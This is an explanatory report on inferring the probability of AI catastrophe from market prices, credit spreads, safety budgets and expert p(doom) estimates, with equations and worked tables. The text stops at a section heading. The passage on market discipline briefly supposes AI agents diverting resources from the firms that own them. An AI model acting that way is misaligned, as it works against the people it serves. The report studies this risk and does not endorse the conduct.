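# Inferring probabilities of AI harm from market prices and expert forecasts when baselines are unstable

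## What it means to infer a probability from a price or a forecast

Bond yields, share prices, insurance premiums, bets, surveys and forecasting panels all depend in some way on what people expect to happen. Economists and forecasters therefore use them to estimate how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause serious harm. Can anyone learn from prices or experts how likely an AI catastrophe is?

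An analyst can infer the probability of AI harm only partly, and only indirectly, from a signal, which here means an observed price, premium, survey answer or forecast. The analyst subtracts a baseline, the value the signal would have if the AI risk were absent, and divides the remainder by an assumed loss. Both the baseline and the loss have to come from other sources. The baseline may also be unstable, meaning that it drifts, jumps or itself responds to AI, so that its past values do not show what it is now.

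Public interest in such numbers jumped in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning that the leading laboratories were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and gave a more than 10% chance of human extinction within the next decade, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said 10% to 20%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives a range that runs from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, at 99.99%, to Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, who considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These experts may not be estimating the same event, and a market price may concern a different event again, even though traders lose money on wrong guesses.

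### Three kinds of harm

AI researchers use "p(doom)" as shorthand for their best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe. Some mean literal extinction, as Axios notes, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* describes that phrase as covering destabilised societies, existential threats and severe misuse. These terms cover at least three kinds of harm, which affect prices differently.

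Operational losses, such as those from a customer data leak, a court award or a data centre without a tenant, fall on particular firms. Any one of them barely affects an investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, therefore argues that firm-specific harms should earn no risk premium, the extra return investors demand for bearing a risk they cannot spread. Shen sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles on AI risks into the domains of an existing taxonomy and tested whether shares that respond to each kind of news earn different returns. Returns differed reliably only for the factor labelled "misinformation". That factor's peaks came mostly from coverage of AI law and policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, so Shen interprets the premium as compensation for uncertainty about regulation. The taxonomy's domain for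 failures of AI systems themselves, the closest one to catastrophe, yielded no usable factor.

A partial disaster is a harm that people survive with lower consumption. Safe assets still pay after it, and investors value those payments more because they are poorer. After extinction, no asset is worth anything to anyone. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, therefore distinguish the two. Fear of a survivable disaster can raise the price of safe bonds and push interest rates down, whereas people who doubt they will be alive have less reason to save, which pushes rates up. An analyst who uses bond prices to infer the probability of "AI catastrophe" without specifying which kind is therefore combining two effects of opposite sign.

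The economic model in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) has separate parameters for a survivable singularity and for extinction. In its main calibration, a singularity, meaning a sudden AI-driven leap in output, raises total consumption by half, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. Another parameter gives the probability that the singularity ends in extinction. Raising the probability of a survivable singularity makes AI stocks more expensive relative to other stocks, because they insure the household against its loss. Raising the probability of extinction reduces this price difference.

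All three harms can affect a single security. When Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the same document as lawsuits and cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic also warned that a safety incident at any other developer could subject its own business to public backlash and sweeping regulation. Shareholders could lose a good deal of money from that backlash and regulation even if the incident killed no one.

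### The general equation

Every inference in this field rearranges one equation:

signal = baseline + probability × loss given event × risk weight + noise

or, in symbols,

*S* = *B* + *p* · *L* · *m* + *ε*

Here *p* is the real-world probability that the harm happens in the period the signal covers. The loss given event, *L*, is the share of the asset, the insured sum or consumption that the harm destroys. The risk weight, *m*, is the value of a dollar to investors in the harmful outcome relative to its value in an average one, and it exceeds one when the harm leaves them poor. The noise, *ε*, is everything else that affects the signal, such as a large investor selling in a hurry.

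The equation follows from the ordinary theory of asset prices. That theory, as Andrews and Farboodi set it out, equates the price of an asset with the expected value of its payoff multiplied by a stochastic discount factor, *M*, which measures what a dollar in each possible future is worth today. Take a promise to pay one dollar in a year's time, of which a share *L* disappears if the harm occurs. Its price is

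E[*M*] − *p* · *L* · E[*M* | harm]

and a perfectly safe promise costs E[*M*]. Divide the first by the second and the risky promise turns out to sell for 1 − *p* · *L* · *m* of the safe one, where *m* is E[*M* | harm] divided by E[*M*]. The discount is *p* · *L* · *m*, and this is also roughly the amount by which the yearly yield on the risky promise exceeds the yield on the safe one.

One observation cannot determine the baseline, the loss, *p* and *m* together. An analyst who knows the baseline and the loss exactly, and faces no noise, can recover the product *p* · *m*, which is the market-implied probability, also called the risk-neutral probability. To isolate *p*, the analyst must also know *m*.

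*Misspecified Recovery* (Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman, 2014) shows that more prices would not be enough to identify probabilities, even in an ideal market with a separate price for every possible outcome. Suppose there are only two outcomes next year. A claim to one dollar if the harm occurs costs 2 cents, and a claim to one dollar if it does not costs 94 cents. Buying both guarantees one dollar for 96 cents, so the market-implied probability of harm is 2/96, or 2.1%. But the two prices depend on three unknowns: the probability of harm and a discount factor for each outcome. Any probability between zero and one fits the prices if the discount factors adjust. A probability of 1% fits if investors value a dollar after the harm at about twice the average, and 4% fits if they value it at about half the average.

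Economists call this a failure of identification, meaning that no amount of the same data would be enough to determine which explanation is correct. Borovička and colleagues give two ways to resolve it. One is to restrict the discount factors, and the other is to use outside evidence, such as a record of how often each outcome has occurred, but no such record exists for an AI catastrophe.

### The simplest case: a corporate bond

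A company's bonds yield more than a government's because the company may default, and the difference is the credit spread. Goodman (2010), in *Derivative Securities*, a set of New York University lecture notes, gives the yields for one October day in 2010. Five-year corporate bonds with an A rating paid 2.67% and Goodman put the safe rate at 1.47%, which leaves a spread of 1.2% a year. The annual hazard is the probability that the default happens in a given year, provided it has not happened before. To extract it, picture a very large portfolio of such bonds. Each year a fraction *λ* of them defaults and the holder loses the part that cannot be recovered, 1 − *R*. If the extra yield *s* exactly covers this loss, then

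*λ* · (1 − *R*) = *s*

and with a recovery of 40% the hazard is 1.2% / 0.6 = 2% a year.

This is the general equation with *S* at 2.67%, *B* at 1.47%, *L* at 0.6, and the unstated assumptions that the noise is zero and the risk weight is one. Suppose that bondholders also want 0.6 points a year for holding something they cannot sell quickly. That payment belongs in the baseline, because they would want it even from a company certain to survive. This leaves 0.6 points for default, so the hazard halves to 1% even though the bond's price has not changed. The table varies both assumptions and projects each hazard forward using Goodman's formula for the chance of surviving *t* years, e^(−*λt*).

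| Part of the spread that pays for default | Recovery | Annual hazard | Default within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 points | 50% | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| 1.2 points | 40% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1.2 points | none | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| 0.6 points | 40% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.6 points | none | 0.6% | 3.0% |

Even the safe rate involves a choice. Goodman added 0.15 percentage points to the Treasury yield to get it, and without that addition the hazard would be 2.25% instead of 2%.

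Goodman warns students not to treat the implied hazard as a prediction of defaults, because it also moves with investors' general aversion to risk. In the same data, the spread on the safest corporate bonds changed by about 14% from one day to the next, and it is hard to believe that anyone's estimate of future bankruptcies changed that much. Hull, Predescu and White found in *Bond prices, default probabilities and risk premiums* that, for a seven-year A-rated bond, the average default probability inferred from the price was almost ten times the one calculated from historical data. Corporate bonds are the favourable case, because analysts can compare the implied probability with past defaults.

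The same arithmetic applies to the cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, a database company that has borrowed heavily to build AI data centres. Investors can insure this debt with a credit default swap, whose buyer pays a yearly premium and collects the loss if the company defaults. In November 2025, five years of cover cost 1.25% of the insured debt a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Morgan Stanley warns Oracle its credit protection nearing record high* (2025). Assuming 40% recovery, that implies a hazard of 2.1% a year, close to that of the textbook bond. The premium reached a record 3.85% on 4 December 2026, according to CNA's *Oracle's five-year CDS widens to new peak, bond yield hits record high*. At the same recovery rate, that implies a hazard of 6.4% a year, or a 27% chance of default over five years.

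According to Mint's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes*, hardly anyone expected Oracle to default soon when the premium on its credit default swaps first climbed in late 2025. Traders bought the swaps because they would gain value if confidence in AI faltered. Morgan Stanley analysts cited by the Los Angeles Times thought that banks hedging their construction loans probably drove much of the trading, and that some of those banks might later unwind their hedges. Such demand can move the premium even if nobody changes their estimate of the probability of default.

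Both newspapers describe Oracle's debt as the credit market's "barometer for AI risk". The risk here is that the AI boom disappoints. The December record came after a report that OpenAI, a large Oracle customer, had missed a revenue target by nearly 20%. The signal therefore reflects operational losses at one firm, and it could well rise on news that AI is weaker than investors hoped.

A better-measured credit spread would not reflect the risk of extinction either. Andrews and Farboodi prove that the ratio between the prices of two payments due on the same date depends only on beliefs about futures in which money still has value. A credit spread compares two such payments, one from a corporate bond and one from a government bond. Extinction would make both bonds worthless, so a higher probability of it lowers both prices by the same proportion. This leaves the spread unchanged, so only the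 level of interest rates can reflect the risk.

### Event, horizon and condition

Bond spreads come as yearly rates and experts tend to speak of decades, so a comparison needs a conversion. If the annual hazard *h* is constant, the cumulative probability over *T* years is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

and, in the other direction,

*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*)

A 10% probability over ten years corresponds to an average annual hazard of 1 − 0.9^0.1, or about 1.05%. Hubinger's "over 10%" within a decade therefore implies at least 1.05% a year. Dividing by ten gives 1%, which is close enough here, but division becomes inaccurate for large probabilities. If Yampolskiy's 99.99% referred to ten years, the annual hazard would be about 60%, while division would give about 10%.

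The constant hazard is an assumption. Someone who expects no dangerous system for five years but still estimates a 10% probability of harm over ten must believe that the annual hazard is zero for the first five years and about 2.1% for the next five. That person would see no reason to pay for protection that expires in 2029, so a low price for it would not be evidence against the ten-year estimate.

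A probability cannot be converted into an annual hazard without a time horizon. Neither Axios nor Mint gives one for Amodei's 25%, and most listeners would not notice the omission. The 25% would mean a hazard of 2.8% a year over ten years, but only 0.4% a year over seventy-five.

Conditional forecasts cause as much trouble, because they don't give an overall probability. In the statement Axios quotes, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control permanently *if* it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, and adds that most people could die *if* it loses control. To get an overall probability, one would have to multiply the chance of building such a system, the chance of losing control given that, and the chance of mass death given the loss of control. *Hedging the Singularity* has the same structure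 with two steps. If a singularity has a 1% chance each year and ends in extinction one time in ten, the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1%, and quoting the one-in-ten figure alone would overstate it a hundredfold.

An estimate is ready for comparison only when it is stated as fully as "a 10% probability that AI causes human extinction before the end of 2036, whatever laboratories and governments do in the meantime". Anyone comparing a price with a forecast should first write out both in that form. Often the two turn out to concern different events, so the comparison stops there.

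### What a price contains that an opinion does not

A market-implied probability differs from a real-world one because people pay more for a dollar that reaches them in hard times. *Market-Based Probabilities*, by Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, illustrates this with house prices. If the market-implied probability of a 20% fall is larger than that of a 20% rise, investors place a higher value today on resources they would receive after a fall, but they may or may not think a fall is more likely. The bank considers this combination of likelihood and value useful to policymakers, who must weigh present costs against future benefits and care how much those benefits will matter when they arrive. For someone who only wants to know how likely a harm is, the weighting by value distorts the estimate.

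An expert's stated probability contains no such weight. Hubinger was not selling a contract that pays out in the event of extinction, so the 10% can be read as a belief without adjustment. But no money was at stake either. A trader who misjudges a default loses money, and other traders can profit by correcting the price, whereas nobody loses anything when a p(doom) is off by a factor of ten. Hinton, whose own figure is among the most quoted, told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are making "a wild guess". Axios suggests that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Some readers also saw Hubinger's post, which came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares, as calculated fear marketing. Such a motive, if it existed, would bias the estimate, and averaging over colleagues at the same company would not remove that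 bias.

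## Setting the size of the loss

The loss enters the general equation twice, once directly and once through the risk weight. An analyst who reads a price correctly but assumes the wrong loss can therefore get a probability that is wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

### What a dollar is worth after a disaster

Economists usually measure people's dislike of risk with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, *γ*. If a disaster leaves people with a fraction *c* of their normal consumption, an extra dollar is worth *c*^(−*γ*) times as much to them as in a normal year.

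Suppose that *γ* is 2 and that a disaster with a true probability of 1% would cut consumption by 40%. The risk weight is 0.6^(−2), or 2.78. A claim that pays $1 if the disaster happens then costs

0.01 × 2.78 = 2.8 cents

before discounting, although on average it pays out only one cent. (Measured against the average outcome, which includes the disaster itself, the weight is 2.73. The gap stays small as long as the disaster is unlikely.)

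Someone who sees only the price has to work backwards. The table shows what a price of 2.8 cents implies under different assumptions about the loss. Its two values of *γ* are the ends of the 95% confidence interval from *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Jin, 2011), which estimated *γ* from share returns and the disaster records of up to 36 countries.

| Assumed fall in consumption | Risk weight if *γ* = 2 | Implied probability | Risk weight if *γ* = 4 | Implied probability |
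|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.38 | 2.0% | 1.92 | 1.5% |
| 40% | 2.78 | 1.0% | 7.72 | 0.36% |
| 60% | 6.25 | 0.44% | 39.1 | 0.07% |
| 90% | 100 | 0.03% | 10,000 | 0.0003% |

A claim that pays out only if humanity goes extinct has a price of zero, whatever the probability, because no asset can deliver consumption after the end of the world. The formula alone would make the price infinite, since the risk weight grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Barro and Jin use the same argument to fix their model, where any chance of the world ending would otherwise make the extra return on shares infinite. They also concede that it may be unreasonable to assume the same *γ* at very low consumption. With *γ* at 2, a 1% chance of a 99% loss of consumption would make a claim to one dollar after that loss worth $100 today, which is implausible.

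The claim may not pay in full even in a disaster that people survive. Barro and Jin found that short-term government debt, normally among the safest assets, had a median real return of −6.2% in 25 wartime crises, compared with 1.4% in 33 peacetime crises. If the seller of the claim can pay only 50 cents on the dollar, the price falls to 1.4 cents, and an analyst who assumes full payment will infer half the true probability. Ignoring a cap on an insurance payout also makes the inferred probability too low.

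### Extrapolating from small losses to large ones

A disaster can come in any size, so some economists estimate a whole distribution of losses. Pindyck and Wang (2009), in *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*, did this with US financial data. In their model, sudden shocks hit the country's capital, which includes skills and know-how as well as machines. Shocks arrive at an average rate of *λ* a year, and the chance that a given shock destroys at least a share *L* of the capital is (1 − *L*)^*α*. The higher the exponent *α*, the rarer the large losses. The probability of at least one shock of that size within *T* years is

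Pr(*T*, *L*) = 1 − exp[−*λT*(1 − *L*)^*α*]

In the 2012 revision of the paper, *λ* is 0.734 and *α* is 23.17, so a shock arrives about every 1.4 years and destroys about 4% of capital on average. The chance that a given shock destroys 15% or more is 0.85^23.17, or 0.023, and multiplying by 0.734 gives an annual chance of 1.7%. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one such loss is 1 − e^(−50 × 0.017), or 57%.

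In *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson put much larger losses into the same formula. Over two centuries, it gave a 1.6 in 100,000 chance of a shock that destroys more than half of all capital, and a one in a hundred trillion chance of one that destroys 80%. Hanson accepted that markets would not price extinction itself, but asked how likely extinction could be if there is almost no chance of losing 95% of capital.

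These numbers are tiny almost entirely because of the exponent. Raising it by one multiplies the chance of a shock of at least 15% by 0.85, but it multiplies the chance of a shock of at least 95% by 0.05. Two calibrations can therefore give similar probabilities for moderate losses and very different ones for near-total losses.

Hanson also tried an exponent of 6.27, which Pindyck and Wang attribute to Barro and Jin, and got an 85% chance of losing half of all capital within two centuries. But he kept Pindyck and Wang's rate of 0.734 shocks a year, which counts shocks of every size. The exponent of 6.27 covers only contractions of about 10% or more, which Barro and Jin give a 3.8% chance each year. Combining that exponent with the higher rate implies a loss of at least 15% about every four years, which is plainly too often.

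Barro and Jin do not prefer the exponent of 6.27 either, because they found that a single power law underestimates the frequency of large disasters. They fitted a second exponent of 4.16 to falls in consumption above 27.5%. Only 22 disasters in their data were that large, and the confidence interval for this exponent runs from 2.66 to 6.14. Pindyck and Wang's own exponent has changed even more. Their draft of January 2011 set *λ* at 0.015 and *α* at 2.374. The table applies each calibration to the same losses.

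| Calibration | Exponent for large losses | Loss of 15% or more, per year | Loss of 50% or more, in 200 years | Loss of 95% or more, in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pindyck and Wang, 2012 | 23.17 | 1.7% | 0.0016% | 1 in 10^28 |
| Overcoming Bias, mixed inputs | 6.27 | 23% | 85% | 1 in 1 million |
| Barro and Jin, one exponent | 6.27 | 2.6% | 17% | 1 in 10 million |
| Barro and Jin, two exponents | 4.16 | 2.3% | 30% | 1 in 40,000 |
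| Pindyck and Wang, 2011 | 2.374 | 1.0% | 44% | 1 in 400 |

Without the mixed inputs, the annual chances of a 15% loss differ by less than a factor of three. The annual chances of a 95% loss differ by a factor of more than 10^25. The two most extreme values come from the same pair of economists, who fitted the same type of curve to largely the same period of US history.

The exponent moved because Pindyck and Wang changed the way they estimated it. In 2011 they assumed that *γ* was 2 and looked for disasters bad enough to explain the equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe assets. When they raised *γ* to 4, the average loss fell from 30% to 17%, because more fearful investors demand the same premium for smaller disasters. In 2012 they used the ups and downs of monthly share returns instead. Solving their equations for the exponent gives

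*α* = 4 × |skewness| / (excess kurtosis × standard deviation)

where skewness measures how lopsided the returns are and excess kurtosis how often they are extreme. Their annual inputs of 0.1156, 0.1374 and 0.145 yield 23.17.

If the excess kurtosis were twice as high and the other inputs the same, the exponent would halve to 11.6 and the rate would fall to 0.092. The annual chance of a 15% loss would hardly change, at 1.4%, but the chance of losing half of all capital within two centuries would rise almost 400-fold, from 0.0016% to 0.6%. Kurtosis depends on the fourth power of each month's distance from the average, so a few unusual months can change it considerably.

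### Samples without extreme events

Pindyck and Wang use data from 1947 to 2008, which contain no sudden loss of 10% or more of the capital stock. They argue that this does not matter, because rational investors assign the correct probabilities even to events that have not happened and price assets accordingly. That defence would hold if the exponent came from prices, but in the 2012 version it comes from the movements of returns. Because the disaster rate in the model never changes, fear of an unprecedented catastrophe would not affect those movements. It would raise the equity premium, which they use to determine *γ*, so their method would count such fear as ordinary risk aversion.

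A quiet period does limit how frequent an event can plausibly be. With an annual hazard of 4.7%, the chance of 62 quiet years is 0.953^62, or 5%, so the quiet period from 1947 to 2008 is evidence against any higher hazard. That includes Pindyck and Wang's own estimate of 6.2% a year for losses of 10% or more, under which the chance of a sample as quiet as theirs would be about 2%.

This sample is less informative about rarer events. The probability of 62 quiet years is 94% if the hazard is 0.1% a year and 100% if it is zero, so nobody could tell the two apart from this sample. Yet a hazard of 0.1% a year means about a 10% chance of catastrophe over a century.

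A longer record helps less than one might hope. Barro and Jin had 2,963 annual observations of consumption and 4,653 of output, and they acknowledge that even this much data cannot rule out "super disasters" with a probability of 0.01% a year. An event that rare has a 61% chance of never appearing in 5,000 observations. The worst cases also tend to be missing, because governments that have collapsed or are fighting wars often stop collecting statistics. Pindyck and Wang point out that many of the recorded disasters belong to three events, the two world wars and the Great Depression, so the observations are far from independent.

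Growiec and Prettner (2025) observe in *The Paradox of Doom* that because extinction can never appear in anyone's data, people readily dismiss it as speculative, however large the true risk may be. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) discuss the broader mistake of treating the worst event so far as the worst possible one, which the writer Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem. They consider this mistake especially serious for AI because analysts cannot even list the events that might occur.

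Their remedy is to have one group write detailed disaster scenarios and have insurance underwriters estimate a probability and a loss for each. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program already does something similar. It has asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The answer is still a judgement, but others can inspect and change the assumptions behind the loss, which is much harder to do with an exponent.

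Hanson acknowledged that a power law fitted to price changes would miss very large disasters that follow a different distribution. This is the central difficulty for AI. A loss of control over AI systems or an engineered pandemic would have different causes from a recession, so the frequency of recessions is weak evidence about either. The other post, Overcoming Bias' *Downturns Are Not Existential Risks*, uses Barro and Jin's exponent to support the narrower claim that economic downturns are unlikely to end civilisation, which the data support much better.

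Hanson also challenged anyone who disagrees with the market to buy options that pay off in huge disasters. But the buyer profits only if the seller can still pay and the buyer is alive to spend the money. The challenge therefore has some force for a 30% loss and very little for a 95% one.

### What people would pay to avoid extinction

A claim on extinction is worthless, but preventing extinction is worth a great deal, because people enjoy the benefit while they are alive. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much by measuring the loss in lives. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

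1% × $10 million = $100,000

per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. If the danger lies ten to twenty years ahead, this could justify spending 5–10% of income a year, depending on how well the spending works.

Jones compares this with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly because people cut back their economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

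To get from willingness to pay to a budget, Jones multiplies three quantities. With *s* as the share of GDP that goes to reducing the risk,

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones considers 0.01 cautious. With a risk of 1% and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, the product of effectiveness, risk and the value of life is 1.8%. The full model assumes a 1% risk of extinction. Spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of the total risk. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, even if people care nothing for future generations. Across ten million simulations with varied assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP.

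In a third of those simulations, however, the best amount to spend was zero. These were mostly cases in which the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

### Inferring perceived risk from safety spending

An analyst might try to run Jones's calculation in reverse, inferring from a society's or company's low spending on AI safety that it may consider the risk small. The spending is the signal, and the analyst divides it by what people would pay to remove each percentage point of risk.

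Even spending on safety is hard to measure. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a laboratory devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by 2023 to work on aligning superintelligence, but the pledge doesn't show how much it used. Outsiders also struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, and some research does both. Gan runs the paper's model with a 75% chance of catastrophe and again with 25%, starting from the same 5% share each time, so the share alone could not show which risk the laboratory faced.

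The inference also requires that people spend close to the right amount. The response to Covid-19 suggests a rate of 4% of GDP for a 0.3% mortality risk, but Jones sees little reason to think this response was optimal. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he calculated that Americans would have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid a mortality risk of 0.44%. If a country spends 1% of GDP on AI safety, the Covid-19 rate implies a perceived risk of 0.075%, while the calculated rate implies 0.016%, which is almost five times smaller.

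Spending nothing can be optimal even when the risk is above zero. By Jones's approximation, a purely selfish society with his baseline assumptions should spend nothing until the risk exceeds about 0.33%. If spending is only a fifth as effective, the threshold rises to about 1.7%. So a low budget may reflect doubt that safety research works rather than confidence that AI is safe.

A further condition is that the people who take precautions must also be the ones who would bear the harm. This was partly true of Covid-19, since people who stayed at home protected themselves, but it is much less true of an AI company. In the model from *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), each owner considers what the firm's own AI agents divert from it but treats the risk common to all firms as given. Owners keep adding AI capacity until the cost of one more unit equals the value of the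 extra dividends, without considering the harm to everyone else.

Jones's figures show how large this gap can be. Suppose 10,000 people own a laboratory. At $100,000 per person, removing a one-percentage-point risk of extinction is worth $1 billion to the owners and $34 trillion to 340 million Americans. The owners could agree with everyone else about the size of the risk and still refuse to spend more than $1 billion to remove it. An analyst who compared their budget with the national figure would understate the risk they perceive by a factor of 34,000. Jones suggested in August 2025 that spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, would be easy to justify, and asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

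Growiec and Prettner argue that a greater threat of extinction reduces the incentive to prevent it. In their model, a family line of constant size discounts the future at exactly the annual hazard of extinction, so a benefit *t* years away counts for (1 − hazard)^*t* of its full value. With a hazard of 0.1%, a benefit thirty years away keeps 97% of its value, but with a hazard of 3% it keeps only 40%. People who fear extinction therefore find long-term investments, including those in safety, less attractive.

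Jones's model gives the opposite result. As the risk rises from 0.5% to 2%, the best level of safety spending rises from 8.3% to 23.2% of GDP. The results differ because a risk that spending can reduce makes safety work more valuable, whereas a risk that nothing can reduce only shortens the future in which that work would bring benefits. A society that considers AI harmless and one that considers catastrophe unavoidable could therefore both spend almost nothing on safety.

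## Setting the baseline and measuring how far it can be trusted

An analyst who knew the loss exactly would still have to estimate what the signal would be without the AI risk. Nobody can observe that value, because there is only one bond market and its prices already reflect whatever investors fear about AI.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal for interest rates. In May 2026, the real (after-inflation) interest rate on 30-year US government bonds was 2.73%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*. The rate averaged 0.71% over the ten years before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and 2.15% from 2023 to 2025. An analyst who treats the earlier decade as normal therefore has about two percentage points to explain, compared with about 0.6 if the later period is the baseline.

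### Past values, comparisons and models

The easiest baseline is an average of past values. Using one assumes that investors were not considering AI risk during the chosen period, and that everything else that determines the signal has stayed the same since. These assumptions conflict because the years that were clearly free of AI fears are also the ones that least resemble the present. The official record is also short. The U.S. Treasury's *Daily Treasury Rates* (2026) notes that the government has published a 30-year real rate only since February 2010, and the rate was mostly below zero for nearly two of those years, during the pandemic.

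Another approach is to subtract the price of something that AI does not threaten but that otherwise behaves in the same way. Studies of single days use placebo dates, ordinary days without AI news, for the same purpose. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the exposures of the two assets to the harm, from zero to one, then

*S*₁ − *S*₂ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂) + *p* · *L* · *m* · (*e*₁ − *e*₂)

Comparing two assets cancels out influences that affect both equally. Suppose the error in each asset's baseline has a standard deviation of one point, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.95. The error in the difference between the baselines then has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.05), or about 0.32 points. If the correlation is below 0.5, the difference is more uncertain than either baseline alone.

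Comparing groups of firms suits harms that hit particular firms. *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, by Lotfi Karoui of the asset manager PIMCO, compares the bonds of hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies, with those of other non-financial firms. Karoui found that investors wanted a growing premium for holding the hyperscalers' 30-year bonds instead of their 10-year ones. But the groups also differed in how much they borrowed. Hyperscalers had issued more than 30% of the year's new 30-year corporate bonds, and Karoui attributes the wider premium largely to that supply.

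Like a credit spread, a comparison of yields between countries cannot reflect the risk of extinction, because both exposures are one and the last term of the equation is therefore zero. When US yields peaked in the autumn of 2026, British 30-year yields passed 6% for the first time since 1998, and French and Japanese yields were near multi-decade highs, according to The Irish Times' *Global bond sell-off pushes 10-year Treasury yield to highest since 2002* (2026). An oil shock or a worldwide fear of extinction would raise yields in all these countries, so subtracting British yields from American ones removes both effects.

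The third option is to calculate the baseline from a model. For interest rates the usual candidate is the neutral rate, or R-star, the real short-term rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. The New York Fed's model put it at 1.65% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.36% in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Bond selloff is likely amplified by obscure economic rate* (2026). The ten-year real rate, from the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*, was 0.4 percentage points above that estimate in May and one point above it in September. The market participants Reuters interviewed thought the true neutral rate was probably higher than the estimate, but none could say by how much. Comparing the neutral rate with a ten-year yield also requires adding a term premium, the extra return investors want for lending over a long period,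 which has to be estimated with another model.

### How baselines move

When a baseline drifts slowly, an average of past values lags behind it. The 30-year real rate rose by about 0.36 points a year between 2023 and 2025. A straight line through those three years reaches 2.8% in May 2026, slightly above the actual figure, so the 0.6-point excess over the 2023–25 average disappears if the drift was normal. A slowly growing fear of AI could have produced the same line, though. (Surveys can drift too, when different people answer each round.)

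A sudden break in the baseline is easier to see afterwards than at the time. The 30-year real rate climbed from −0.14% in January 2022 to 1.71% in October, while the Federal Reserve raised interest rates to fight inflation. This rise came before ChatGPT was released, and it was larger than almost any AI risk under discussion would produce.

A baseline is hardest to set when AI itself changes it. The baseline should exclude only the AI risk in question, so it should include AI's other effects on the economy. Borrowing to build data centres raises interest rates, and so do hopes of faster growth, which encourage people to invest more and save less. An analyst who subtracts a pre-AI average will count these increases as fear of catastrophe.

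Economists disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Dolan, in *Bond yields may finally be baking in an AI world*, argues that heavy investment and rising productivity are lifting the neutral rate. He also cites the economist Dario Perkins, who thinks yields probably won't stay higher permanently unless workers' share of income recovers. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* argues that AI lowers the neutral rate, partly based on how bond yields have moved around AI releases. Workers who fear for their jobs may save more, and faster growth would increase tax revenue and make government debt safer. Either effect would push yields down and could hide any rise caused by fear of extinction.

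### From an error in the baseline to an error in the probability

Rearranging the general equation and ignoring noise gives

*p* = (*S* − *B*) / (*L* · *m*)

If the analyst sets the baseline too low by some amount, the whole of that amount ends up in the numerator. Hence

error in the probability = error in the baseline / (loss × risk weight)

Let *r* be the real interest rate without any risk of extinction and *h* the annual probability of extinction. A safe bond that pays one inflation-adjusted dollar next year sells for (1 − *h*)/(1 + *r*) today, so its yield is roughly *r* + *h*. The divisor for a safe bond and extinction is therefore one, and an uncertainty of one percentage point in *r* produces an equal uncertainty in *h*. If *h* is 1%, the probability of extinction over 30 years is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%.

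The table applies the same division to other assets. Each row assumes that the analyst set the baseline one point a year too low and that the true hazard is zero.

| Asset and harm | Loss × risk weight | False annual hazard | False probability over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond that becomes worthless in a disaster that cuts consumption by 40% (*γ* = 2) | 2.78 | 0.36% | 10% |
| Safe bond, extinction | 1 | 1.0% | 26% |
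| Corporate bond with 40% recovery, risk weight of one | 0.6 | 1.7% | 40% |
| Asset that loses a tenth of its value, risk weight of one | 0.1 | 10% | 96% |

An asset that would lose little value in the event is a poor measure of the event's probability, because dividing by that small loss magnifies any error in the baseline. A large risk weight reduces the error, but only if the analyst knows the weight.

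### How much one reading can teach

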